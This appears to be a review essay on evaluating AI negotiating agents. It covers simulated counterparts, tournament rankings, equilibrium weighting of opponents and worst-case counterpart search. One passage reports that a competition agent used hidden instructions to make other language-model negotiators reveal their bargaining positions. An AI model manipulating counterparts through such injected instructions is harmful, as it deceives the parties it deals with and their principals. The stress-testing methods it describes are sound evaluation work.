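A simulated conversation can look realistic and still end in a way a real one wouldn't. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and showed crowd workers four-utterance excerpts. The workers correctly identified the simulated ones only 44.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But excerpts that short can't show whether simulated meetings reach the same decisions as real ones, or any decision at all. The ending matters most for an AI negotiator because it determines the score.

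Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, shows how wrong the endings of simulated negotiations can be. Five AI agents negotiate a regulation, such as limits on banks' trading or rules for cutting electricity use in an emergency. One agent represents a public authority, which decides any issue still open after 15 turns. At each turn, one agent sees its private aims and the last five turns. It then chooses to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave, and gives a short reason.

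Andric tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. Without structured notes, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement, including all 135 in which the models could reason privately before answering.

When each agent kept a notebook with five headings (its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state, its view of the opponents, and the open issues), 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. Andric then tried more room to write, a general-purpose notebook, free private thinking and a ready-made summary of everyone's concessions, mostly with Gemini, and none produced an agreement. The agents seem to have needed to keep track of the bargaining themselves, though Andric can't say exactly why this helped.

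The failures looked very different. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 made a counterproposal on every turn of every run. DeepSeek softened its position in 14 of its 15 electricity negotiations, and no two of the 15 followed the same path. Neither model ever reached agreement, but an evaluator who checked only for variety would reject GPT-5.2 and approve DeepSeek.

Scripted agents showed that agreement was possible under the same rules:

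| Scripted strategy | Runs with agreement, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| Concede as the deadline approaches | 14 |
| The same, with random variation | 13 |
| A mixture of strategies | 13 |
| Accept anything good enough | 7 |
| Never concede | 0 |
| Concede only after someone else does | 0 |

The last row may help explain DeepSeek's results, since a group can look flexible and still never finish if everyone waits for someone else to move.

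Andric proposes a test that a simulator can fail in either direction. If all n runs end the same way, the lower end of a 95% interval for the true rate of that ending is

lower bound = n ÷ (n + 3.84)

With 15 failures in 15 runs, the true failure rate is probably at least 80%. That is far above the roughly 16% of offers that people reject in ultimatum games, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. By contrast, 42 of 45 Gemini runs with the notebook ended in compromise, which is also more uniform than the results in the human studies Andric cites. Andric therefore uses the notebook only to show that agreement is possible, and doesn't recommend it as a way to imitate people.

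The main weakness is that no people played these scenarios. The other parties lose nothing from the authority's decision, so refusing to concede might be sensible. The successful scripts show that agents can agree, but not that people would. Still, a simulator whose talks nearly always fail is little use for testing a delegate, because the delegate can rarely affect whether there is a deal.

The failure can also vary with the set-up, even for the same model. GPT-5.2 was one of the nine models in Liang and Xu's two-party negotiations, almost all of which ended in agreement. Those negotiations had fewer parties, different issues and no authority to settle unresolved issues. The evaluator therefore needs to check how negotiations end in the exact set-up being used, including its memory and instructions, and can't rely on the same model's results elsewhere.

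To estimate the expected outcome, the simulator has to match how widely prices vary and how often talks fail, as well as the average price. Suppose that all the simulated van sellers settle at $9,000, while half of real sellers settle at $8,200 and half at $9,800, which also averages $9,000. A buyer with a limit of $9,500 would save $500 every time in the simulation. With real sellers, the buyer would save $1,300 half the time and walk away the other half, for an average saving of $650.

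### Evidence that models do bargain like people

Some studies are more encouraging. In Mecalux's *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, Kirshner and co-authors describe an experiment in which language models played retailers and suppliers negotiating a wholesale price and order quantity. The researchers compared the results with those of people in a 2021 experiment by Davis and Hyndman. According to Vaccaro and Curhan's summary of the published study, from 2026, the models' behaviour was generally human-like, but they reached agreement more often than people did.

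Liang and Xu describe another 2026 study, by Chen and Huang, in which people played the retailer and language models played the supplier. The models reproduced many patterns found when both sides are human. However, they bargained stably only when given explicit guidance about their lowest acceptable profit, so the resemblance depended partly on how the researchers set them up.

Personality may also affect language models and people in similar ways. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Curhan and their colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better, and dominant agents got more value from the deals they made. The dominance result fits classic theories of human negotiation. The evidence on warmth in people is less consistent, and the paper cites one experiment in which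 a warm tone led to worse financial results in bargaining.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the differences described earlier, because a simulator can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. For example, if simulated sellers concede twice as much to a polite buyer as real ones do, a delegate that is more polite but less firm may rank too high. Testing whether a given simulator's scores predict results with people therefore requires new human data.

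### When the real counterpart is also an AI

A counterpart doesn't need to resemble a person if the delegate will face other AI agents. Liang and Xu argue that the central question for a firm is whether its negotiating agents serve its interests, rather than whether they bargain like people. They point out that Walmart already uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. A supplier's delegate that will face one of these agents should probably practise against a similar counterpart, even one that bargains in ways no person would.

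*Towards Fair and Trustworthy Agent-to-Agent Negotiations in Consumer Settings* (2025) studies consumer deals with AI agents on both sides. It notes that most work on shopping and sales agents assumes the other side is human.

But many real counterparts will still be people. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that half of all companies will use AI-powered tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027. A tool that helps a human buyer draft an email is very different from an agent that makes binding offers. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) studies a third arrangement, in which a person negotiates with a chatbot, and reports that companies use such systems mainly for non-critical purchases.

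Using a language model to simulate another AI agent doesn't guarantee a realistic test either. Liang and Xu also had flagship models from different companies negotiate with each other. Google's model got 67% of the surplus on average as a buyer, while Alibaba's kept only 27% as a seller. Instructions can matter even more than the choice of model. The patience that Liang and Xu assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the surplus was divided. A real company's agent may also have approval rules and cost checks, which they deliberately left out. An evaluator who guesses the wrong model, instructions or rules may simulate an AI counterpart as poorly as a human one.

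When the counterpart is human, the evaluator needs to know how people treat an AI delegate, which may differ from how they treat each other. The people in the house, chip and jersey experiments all negotiated with other people. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who realise they are facing a generous AI may become more aggressive. According to Vaccaro and Curhan, some studies have found close similarities between human and AI negotiations, while others have found important differences.

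In the van buyer's case, most private sellers will probably negotiate for themselves, while a large dealer may use an AI agent. The test therefore needs both kinds of counterpart, and the evaluator has to estimate how often the delegate will meet each.

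## How the mix of opponents changes the ranking

Suppose the principal has to choose between two policies for buying the van. The patient policy raises its offers slowly and waits for the seller to come down. The quick policy makes a reasonable offer early and settles. Some sellers are firm and hardly lower their price, while others yield. The policies' average surplus shares are:

| | Firm sellers | Yielding sellers |
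| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient policy | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Quick policy | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If a fraction f of sellers are firm, the expected outcomes are

patient = 0.20f + 0.80(1 − f) = 0.80 − 0.60f

quick = 0.40f + 0.50(1 − f) = 0.50 − 0.10f

The two policies' scores are equal at f = 0.6, so the patient policy is better only if fewer than 60% of sellers are firm. At 40% it leads by 0.10, and at 70% it trails by 0.05. More runs would make the four scores in the table more precise, but they wouldn't help estimate f, which depends on the market the delegate will enter.

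An evaluator can easily set f by accident. In a test with five firm sellers and five yielding ones, the patient policy leads, 0.50 to 0.45. If someone then adds five reworded copies of the firm sellers, two-thirds of the sellers are firm and the quick policy leads, 0.43 to 0.40, even though the test has no new kind of seller. Weighting each kind of seller is therefore safer than weighting each simulated seller. Reporting the break-even point and the separate scores against each kind also helps, because a principal who knows the local van market may be able to estimate f better than the evaluator can.

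### Why no policy is best against every opponent

A third policy might avoid the choice by identifying which kind of seller it faces and adapting. If it could do this without lowering its score, it would get 0.40 against firm sellers and 0.80 against yielding ones, and would never do worse than the other two. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* that no policy is best against every possible opponent in either of two common test games, one where a buyer and a seller negotiate a price and one where two players trade resources they value differently.

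Their result is stronger than that. Let M be the number of different messages a delegate could send with an offer. For any policy, there is an opponent against which

the policy's expected gain ≤ (the best possible gain against that opponent) ÷ M

The proof constructs this opponent around the policy's least likely opening message, which has a probability of at most 1/M if there are M possible messages. The opponent accepts any offer that comes with that message and doesn't leave it worse off. It refuses all other offers, which ends the game. The policy therefore gets a deal in at most one of every M games on average, while a policy designed for this opponent would always send that message and take the whole surplus. With 1,000 possible messages, the first policy gets at most a thousandth of the surplus on average.

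Real van sellers don't require buyers to say a secret phrase, so the size of this loss has little practical meaning. But the same problem arises in ordinary negotiations, because the delegate has to make its first move before it knows whom it is facing. One seller might accept an opening offer of $8,000, while another walks away from any opening offer below $9,000. A delegate that can't tell them apart will sometimes overpay the first or lose the deal with the second.

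The proposition doesn't rule out a policy that is best against every seller the principal is likely to meet, but an evaluator would have to test whether one exists. Liu and colleagues wrote seven sets of instructions for a language model, which told it, for example, to be cunning, to act desperate, to insist on fairness or to respond in kind. Even among these seven, none was consistently the best when they paired every set with every other in the price negotiation.

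A delegate that meets the same counterpart repeatedly has more chances to adapt, but it may not use them. In another experiment, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times in a row. Before each negotiation, the models received a list of the earlier prices and rewards and were told to improve. With most combinations of instructions, the average reward in the last five negotiations was about the same as in the first five.

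### Ranking by average score

In the main league of the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), each program negotiates with the others and is usually ranked by its average utility. This average gives equal weight as an opponent to every program submitted that year, so one that nobody would use in practice counts as much as the winner.

*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) examines how much the mix of opponents mattered in the 2011 competition. Eighteen programs played a qualifying round of 16,524 negotiations, and the eight with the highest averages advanced to the final. The finalists faced only each other, so a program that had qualified by exploiting weak opponents could no longer do so. For their analysis, Baarslag and colleagues ran the final 30 times.

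The finalists also negotiated against two simple scripts, one that conceded steadily and one that never conceded. How much a finalist conceded to the first script was closely related to how well it did in the competition, and the best finalists exploited that script. The relationship was weaker against the script that never conceded. Some finalists accepted a poor deal rather than none, while others held out and risked getting nothing.

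The most adaptive programs coped well with a variety of opponents, but they didn't necessarily win. Some other programs did well in the tournament only when they could exploit weaker opponents, and not necessarily against the top programs or copies of themselves. An average score can hide this, because a very good deal with a weak opponent makes up for a failed negotiation with a strong one. Whether relying on weak opponents is a fault depends on the principal, since someone who will mostly face weak negotiators should want a delegate that exploits them.

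The competition has since changed its tasks many times. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* now also rewards a program for misleading its opponents about what it wants. The league's latest leaderboard, from a tournament of 25,600 negotiations, still lists a single score for each program. The leader has 5,154 points, about 1% more than the runner-up's 5,092.

### The 2022 league

The most thorough study of how opponents affect these rankings comes from the 2022 league, in which programs could learn from one negotiation to the next. Renting describes both the competition and a much larger rerun. Nineteen programs took part, and 11 of them used the opportunity to learn. Each program met every other program 50 times in a row, was given its opponent's name, and could save notes about it.

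The organisers generated a new scenario for every negotiation, with 4 to 10 issues and about 200 to 10,000 possible deals, so no program could benefit from having seen a scenario before. The two sides had 60 seconds to agree, and both scored zero if they failed. Since a random scenario may favour one side, the organisers erased the notes and repeated the whole tournament with the two utility functions swapped. The rerun included 427,500 negotiations.

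The rerun also included a repaired version of LuckyAgent2022, a program that had bugs in the competition. In the official results, DreamTeam109Agent had beaten ChargingBoul by 0.7247 to 0.7238. In the rerun, ChargingBoul came first with 0.739, the repaired program second with 0.724, and DreamTeam109Agent third with 0.721. The official gap was tiny, so part of the change may be chance. But repairing one program can also change the order of the others, because each of them negotiates with it.

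#### Turning learning off

Renting then ran the tournament with learning switched off, by deleting every program's notes after each negotiation.

| Program | Learns? | Rank with learning on | Rank with learning off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChargingBoul | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | Yes | 3 | 17 |
| LearningAgent | Yes | 7 | 18 |
| MiCROAgent | No | 10 | 14 |
| SmartAgent | Yes | 19 | 8 |

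Renting concludes that learning helps, since the top four programs all learned and the programs that learned averaged a utility of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the rest. But better programmers may have been more likely to include learning. ChargingBoul also came first when learning was off, and SmartAgent did much worse when it was on.

The experiment also switched off all the programs' notes at once, so DreamTeam109Agent's rise from 17th to third combines the effect of its own learning with the effect of everyone else's. The effect of other programs' learning is visible in the rank of MiCROAgent, which rose four places even though it never learns and so behaved the same way in both tournaments. To isolate the effect of one program's learning, an evaluator would have to delete only that program's notes.

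Learning also makes the ranking depend on how long the tournament lasts. When a tournament ran for 1,000 rounds instead of 50, scores changed noticeably until about round 400, and the order kept changing slightly after that. One learner, AgentFO2, got worse as it gained experience.

#### Every program can win

To see how much the ranking depended on which programs had entered, Renting recalculated it for all 524,268 (2¹⁹ − 20) groups of two or more of the 19 programs. This didn't require new negotiations, because each program used only information about its current opponent and their history together. Renting could leave out the results that involved programs outside the group.

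Every program came first in at least one group. ChargingBoul, the overall winner, came first in about 179,000 groups, or 34%. SmartAgent, which was last overall, came first in 583, and GEAAgent in only 50. The full ranking is therefore informative, since a program near the bottom needs an unusual set of opponents to win. The order near the top is much less reliable. SuperAgent finished just behind DreamTeam109Agent overall but won about 90,000 groups to DreamTeam109Agent's 58,000.

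These counts assume every group is equally likely, which is no more realistic than assuming every opponent is. They show how sensitive the ranking is to the mix of opponents, but they don't estimate each program's chance of winning in practice.

The ranking also depended on the scenarios, which Renting divided into three groups by how strongly the two sides' interests conflicted. DreamTeam109Agent came first in the group with the strongest conflict and seventh in the group with the weakest.

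#### The winner was not the best choice against itself

The average scores for individual pairs show where these reversals come from. Each row below gives one program's average utility against four opponents. The scores are from another run, in which programs also negotiated with copies of themselves.

| Program | Against DreamTeam109Agent | Against ChargingBoul | Against SuperAgent | Against MiCROAgent |
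| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChargingBoul | 0.705 | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.764 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.743 | 0.797 | 0.744 | 0.623 |
| SuperAgent | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| MiCROAgent | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.657 | 0.820 |
| SmartAgent | 0.921 | 0.556 | 0.492 | 0.181 |

SmartAgent, the worst program on average, had the highest score of the 19 against DreamTeam109Agent, the official winner. SmartAgent averaged 0.921 in that pairing, and DreamTeam109Agent averaged 0.445. But SmartAgent did terribly against MiCROAgent. ChargingBoul won the tournament by doing fairly well against nearly everyone, though it didn't have the highest score against any of the four opponents in the table, one of which was itself.

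Renting treated the full table as a meta-game in which two principals each choose one of the 19 programs to negotiate for them. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither principal could do better by switching programs alone. There is an equilibrium where both principals choose SuperAgent, with an average utility of 0.767, and another where both choose MiCROAgent, with 0.820. By this standard MiCROAgent was the best program in the league, although it never learns and had finished tenth in the rerun.

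MiCROAgent does well against competitive opponents, which are the ones that matter in an equilibrium. It does worse against weak ones because it fails to exploit them or to reach a deal. It reached agreement in only 71% of its negotiations, and it averaged 0.104 against ProcrastinAgent. A principal who expects to meet ProcrastinAgent often should choose a different agent, even if MiCROAgent ranks well in the equilibrium analysis.

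Renting finds neither ranking satisfactory. The average assumes all opponents are equally common, although people would probably stop using the weak programs once the results were public. The equilibrium assumes everyone knows the whole table and chooses perfectly. Renting also rejects Elo ratings, the system used in chess, because they assume skill is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C) and because adding copies of a program changes the ratings.

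### MiCRO, a strategy that only counts offers

MiCROAgent uses a strategy called MiCRO, short for "minimal concession in reply to new offers". Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, describe its rules:

1. Before the talks, list every possible deal from best to worst for your own side.
2. On each turn, count how many different offers you have made and how many different offers you have received.
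3. If you haven't made more than you have received, propose the next deal on your list. Otherwise, repeat one of your earlier offers at random.
4. Never propose a deal below your reservation value.
5. Accept an offer if it is at least as good for you as the lowest offer you are currently willing to make.

Suppose a MiCRO buyer opens the van negotiation and prices move in steps of $500, starting at $8,000.

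| Seller's price | Different offers received | Different offers made | Buyer's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 0 | 0 | $8,000 |
| $11,000 | 1 | 1 | $8,500 |
| $10,500 | 2 | 2 | $9,000 |
| $10,500 again | 2 | 3 | Repeats an earlier offer |
| $10,000 | 3 | 3 | $9,500 |
| $9,500 | 4 | 4 | Accepts, because its next offer would have been $10,000 |

The buyer concedes only when the seller does, and by the smallest possible step. It doesn't try to work out what the seller wants, has no settings to tune, and needs only a ranking of the deals rather than exact utilities. But if the seller stops making new offers, the buyer stops too, and the talks can run out of time even though a deal was possible. This may have happened with ProcrastinAgent.

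De Jonge introduced MiCRO in 2022 and found that it outperformed top programs from several earlier competitions. It finished ninth of 19 in the official 2022 results and second of 15 in 2023. Unlike most strong competitors, MiCRO doesn't try to model the opponent's preferences, which should put it at a serious disadvantage. Its success suggested that the test scenarios gave little reward for modeling them. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that MiCRO's creators don't recommend it for practical use and see it as a tool for checking whether a test is hard enough.

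The scenarios may be too easy because of a kind of symmetry. In many of those from 2012 and 2013, two MiCRO programs that work down their lists at the same pace will reach a deal close to the ideal compromise, so knowing what the other side wants can add very little. To check whether randomly generated scenarios avoid this, Renting compared the deal that two MiCRO programs would reach with the deal that has the highest total utility. The two deals had the same total utility in about a third of the 2022 scenarios, and their totals differed by no more than 0.025 in about half.

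Symmetry doesn't fully explain MiCRO's results, though. Renting expected MiCRO to benefit most from the symmetrical scenarios, but all the programs did better on them, and the ranking was about the same as on the other scenarios. MiCRO's results are still a good reason to include a simple policy in any test. If a sophisticated delegate can't beat the simple policy, either the delegate's extra abilities don't work or the test doesn't require them.

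### Rivals for the same customers

The opponents discussed so far were all counterparts, but a delegate may also have rivals on its own side, such as other buyers who want the same van. In the freight tournament run by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, nine programs played carriers, which transport goods, and versions of the same nine played shippers, which have goods to send. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time, with up to six turns for each side.

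A matching procedure then decided which agreed deals went ahead. Shippers preferred the cheapest carrier, and carriers preferred the shipper that paid most. A carrier could therefore agree on a price but lose the job to a cheaper rival and earn nothing.

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran 400 rounds with nine programs on each side. In two further versions, they removed two programs from one side, rotating through all 36 pairs so that no program had an advantage. The table gives the share of rounds in which a carrier got a job and its average margin over the route's reference price, counting rounds without a job as zero.

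| Carrier program | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained in isolated negotiations | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Trained against rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| Optimiser | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| Fixed rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The first program learned by trial and error, negotiating with one shipper at a time and never facing a rival. It earned more than any other carrier when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it got a job in only 16% of rounds and fell to fifth place, while the optimiser rose from fifth to first.

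Some decline was unavoidable because, with seven shippers and nine carriers, the average carrier could have had a job in at most 78% of rounds. The isolated program did much worse than this because it held out for high prices. It earned about $250 on each job it won, compared with about $100 for the optimiser. An evaluator who tested it against one shipper at a time would have seen the high prices but not the lost jobs.

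The second program, which was trained against rivals, kept getting jobs in all three markets. The training wasn't necessarily responsible, because the program with fixed rules also kept getting jobs and had no training. The second program also earned little, which De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute to a flaw in how they trained it. The input describing how its other negotiations were going never varied during training, so the program couldn't learn to use it. The tournament therefore can't show how well this kind of training would work without the flaw.

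A smaller experiment added nine language models, one at a time, to a market with three of the programs. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, and the other four were inconclusive. The best of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of all the shippers, but as a carrier it earned $25 per round, while the best program earned $69. The nine were older open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

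### A population written by people

The programs in these tournaments came from researchers and students. In February 2025, a group led from MIT drew its opponents from a wider public, recruiting contestants through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. *Advancing AI Negotiations* reports that 278 people from more than 40 countries, ranging from students to professional negotiators, wrote instructions for 451 language-model negotiators.

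In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each role-play. They negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. Including the preliminary round, there were 180,098 negotiations. The organisers scored the agents on the value they won, the value both sides created, the impression they left on the counterpart and the number of turns they needed.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* used GPT-4.5 to rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions did better overall because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the rental and employment negotiations. Dominant agents got better terms but had more failed negotiations.

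Contestants chose how warm to make their agents, so the people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. A stronger test would change only the warmth of each set of instructions.

Even if warmth itself caused the difference, its value would depend on the opponents. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations at an average share of 0.50, and a dominant one closes 75% at 0.56. The warm agent is ahead, averaging 0.45 per negotiation to the dominant agent's 0.42. Now suppose their counterparts have such poor alternatives that they almost never leave, and both agents close 95%. If their average shares stay the same, the dominant agent is ahead, 0.53 to 0.48. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, says in an interview with Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because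 that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly.

The counterparts were also all language models, which made some unusual tactics effective. One of the agents that won the most value used hidden instructions to make its counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. Walsh points out that people would probably recognise such instructions as inappropriate, so this agent might rank lower if some of its counterparts were human.

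## Weighting opponents by equilibrium and testing the worst case

An evaluator who can't estimate how often the delegate will meet each kind of opponent may count them all equally. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this questionable and instead weight each opponent by how often sensible principals would use it. They think results against policies that bargain badly should count for much less, since few principals would knowingly use such policies.

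In *Improved EGT-based Robustness Analysis of Negotiation Strategies in Multi-agent Systems*, Song, Hao and colleagues object, as Renting does, that ranking the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition by average score ignores people's ability to switch to a better program.

### Building the meta-game

The weights come from a meta-game like the one Renting built for the 2022 negotiation league. The evaluator:

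1. lists the candidate policies;
2. simulates every pair many times, including each policy against a copy of itself;
3. enters each policy's average score against each opponent in the table;
4. finds a Nash equilibrium, which is a mix of policies from which nobody gains by switching;
5. scores every policy against that mix.

Seventeen policies make 153 pairs, so simulating them usually takes the most computation. Li and Wellman assign the two roles at random in each run, which suits a delegate that both buys and sells. For a delegate that only buys vans, the evaluator would list buying policies for one side and selling policies for the other.

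Suppose there are only two policies, Hard and Soft, with these average surplus shares:

| | Against Hard | Against Soft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Soft | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Two Hard negotiators rarely reach a deal. If a fraction h of opponents are Hard, then

Hard's score = 0.10h + 0.70(1 − h) = 0.70 − 0.60h

Soft's score = 0.20h + 0.50(1 − h) = 0.50 − 0.30h

Hard earns more than Soft when the share of Hard opponents, h, is below 2/3, so principals have a reason to switch to it, and Soft earns more when h is above 2/3. At h = 2/3, both policies earn 0.30 and nobody gains by switching. The table also has two equilibria in which one principal always uses Hard and the other always uses Soft. Evaluators can't tell from the table which principal would settle for Soft, so they usually assume that both sides choose from the same mix.

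A new policy that earns 0.02 against Hard and 0.80 against Soft ranks first under equal weights, at 0.41, ahead of Hard at 0.40 and Soft at 0.35. Against the equilibrium mix, it earns only 0.28 (two-thirds of 0.02 plus one-third of 0.80). Its regret, the gap between its score and that of the best available policy against the same mix, is 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02. The new policy led under equal weights because of its high score against Soft, which makes up only a third of the equilibrium mix.

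Hard and Soft both have a regret of zero, as does every policy in an equilibrium mix, so regret can't show which of the two is better.

The newcomer's regret of 0.02 is also less certain than it looks, because errors in the table change the weights as well as the scores. If Soft's true score against Hard were 0.25 instead of 0.20, the equilibrium would be 57% Hard and the newcomer's regret would be 0.003. If it were 0.15, the equilibrium would be 80% Hard and the regret 0.044. Errors of this size are common with 100 runs per pair and a standard deviation of 0.30. The evaluator should resample the runs behind each cell, recompute the equilibrium and the regrets each time, and report the range.

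### Does regret rank policies differently in practice?

Li and Wellman compared 14 training methods and three simple scripts in a game where two players divide a pool of goods. The players value the goods differently, but the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each. Because the same training method can produce policies that bargain differently, they ran each method ten times with different random seeds. They ran 20,000 simulations for each pair of policies, then built a million meta-games by resampling from the ten seeds, so their intervals include variation between training runs.

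These are some of the results when the players had ten rounds and delay cost nothing:

| Method | Regret | Equal-weight average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R-NaD with search | 0.002 | 6.16 |
| G-Search | 0.010 | 6.22 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 5.98 |
| IDPPO with search | 0.480 | 6.09 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 4.02 |
| Soft | 3.189 | 3.77 |

R-NaD and IDPPO both learn by playing against themselves. Search means looking ahead at possible continuations before each move, and G-Search also does this during training. IDPPO with search ranked third of the 17 by average score but eighth by regret, while R-NaD without search ranked sixth by average score and third by regret.

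Li and Wellman conclude that regret is better at identifying the most robust methods. The same four methods had the lowest regret in both the ten-round version of the game and a version where talks could collapse after any round and delay reduced the payoffs. But the equal-weight average also put three of them on top in the ten-round version and all four in the other, so the choice of measure made only a modest practical difference. In both versions, the methods faced only opponents from among the 17.

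The scripts' results depended more on the rules. Tough rejects every offer and always demands a division that is best for itself, while Soft accepts everything. Tough had lower regret than Soft in the ten-round game, but when talks could collapse, Tough's regret rose to 4.54, compared with 4.16 for random moves.

### The Michigan study of language models

Smithline, Mascioli, Wellman and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied the method to language models in a 2025 paper, *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They treated each model together with its prompt as one policy. Nine language-model variants, agents trained by trial and error, and some simple scripts negotiated over how to divide items that they valued differently.

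The group estimated the payoff table, found its equilibria and measured each agent's regret at those equilibria. They also measured welfare, the total value the two sides received, and envy-freeness, which means neither side would prefer the other's share. They used resampling to measure the uncertainty of each estimate.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid script called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Gradually adding strategic advice to the prompts reduced the models' blatant mistakes.

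This ranking of models is now out of date. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 30 models and over 5,000 games, reports that more capable models create more joint value and also take more from weaker opponents. An equilibrium among early-2025 models is therefore a poor guide to the opponents a delegate would meet today, and the evaluator has to rebuild the table as new models appear.

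The result with Tough is still useful because it shows a gap in equilibrium weighting. If no sensible principal would use Tough, it gets no weight at equilibrium, and a delegate that gives in to it has no extra regret. But a principal may meet a seller who bargains like Tough.

### Searching for the most damaging counterpart

In worst-case testing, the evaluator freezes the delegate's policy and looks for the counterpart that does it the most damage. Finding that counterpart is an ordinary learning problem because the delegate's way of responding is fixed. A program can learn by trial and error which offers and messages work best against the delegate.

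An evaluator searching for the worst-case counterpart has to define damage carefully. A seller who refuses every offer leaves any buyer with zero gain, so the evaluator learns nothing about the buyer being tested by finding one. In chess or poker, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent that gains the most also does the most damage. In a negotiation, both sides can lose, so it makes more sense to reward the counterpart for its own gain, or for getting the delegate to break its limit.

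Even a good search can miss a large weakness. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) compared a search that learns from experience with an older one that relies on hand-written poker knowledge. They tested both on three crude poker policies whose weaknesses they could calculate exactly.

| Frozen policy | Share of the weakness found by the learned search | Share found by the hand-written search |
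| --- | --- | --- |
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each of the two searches missed about a third of the weakness of one very simple policy, but in each case the other search found nearly all of it. This is a good reason to run several kinds of search and keep the strongest counterpart. For the same reason, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which concerns systems of many interacting agents, trains three opponents by different methods. It still describes the result as a lower bound, since a better opponent may exist.

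If the search finds a counterpart that exploits the delegate, the evaluator can run that counterpart on new scenarios to confirm the damage. If it finds none, a different method or more computing time might still find one. The evaluator can learn more from a failed search by running the same search on delegates with planted flaws, such as one that accepts any price after hearing "final offer" three times. If the search finds most of the planted flaws, the real delegate probably doesn't have an equally obvious one.

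Searches can also compare versions of a delegate. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a program learned to exploit frozen versions of Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Against more advanced versions, the program's reward fell to about 0.25 units per round. Solly had become harder for this program to exploit, though a different program might have found new weaknesses.

If the delegate is slow or expensive to run, the evaluator can search for a worst-case counterpart using a faster or cheaper imitation of the delegate. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) did this for SearchBot, which plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. The evaluator should then run the resulting counterpart against the real delegate, because the imitation may have flaws that the delegate lacks.

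Choosing a difficult persona by hand is easier than searching for one, but it is a weaker test of the worst case. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer by trial and error, then tested its robustness against a seller who begs for a quick deal. The buyer's average reward was 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4, and training had cut the share of runs in which the buyer exceeded its budget from 7.8% to 0.2%. However, a buyer could face more dangerous sellers than one desperate to close.

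A worst-case score also doesn't show how hard the weakness was to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both lose every game against their worst opponent. To distinguish the two players, the researchers suggest reporting how much training the opponent needed. For a negotiator, the evaluator should also read the transcripts, since a weakness triggered by a strange string of words that no seller would type is a much smaller concern than one triggered by a repeated demand.

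### Which equilibrium?

A meta-game can have several equilibria that give different verdicts, as the 2022 negotiation league did. The newcomer's regret of 0.02 depended on nobody else using it. Suppose that two copies of the newcomer share a habit that lets them split the surplus evenly, for 0.50 each, while Hard earns 0.05 against the newcomer and Soft earns 0.18. There are now three equilibria in which both sides choose from the same mix:

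| Hard | Soft | Newcomer | Newcomer's regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.02 |
| 63% | 34% | 4% | 0 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

If everyone uses the newcomer, Hard's regret is 0.45 and Soft's is 0.32, so the newcomer, which had looked slightly worse than both, is far better.

One response is to agree on a rule for choosing among the equilibria. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which uses the equilibrium with the highest entropy, the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Li and Wellman use the same rule because it rewards policies that cope with a wide range of rational opponents. In the example, this equilibrium is the middle row. But the table gives no reason to expect real principals to end up there, and whether the newcomer has any regret depends only on the rule.

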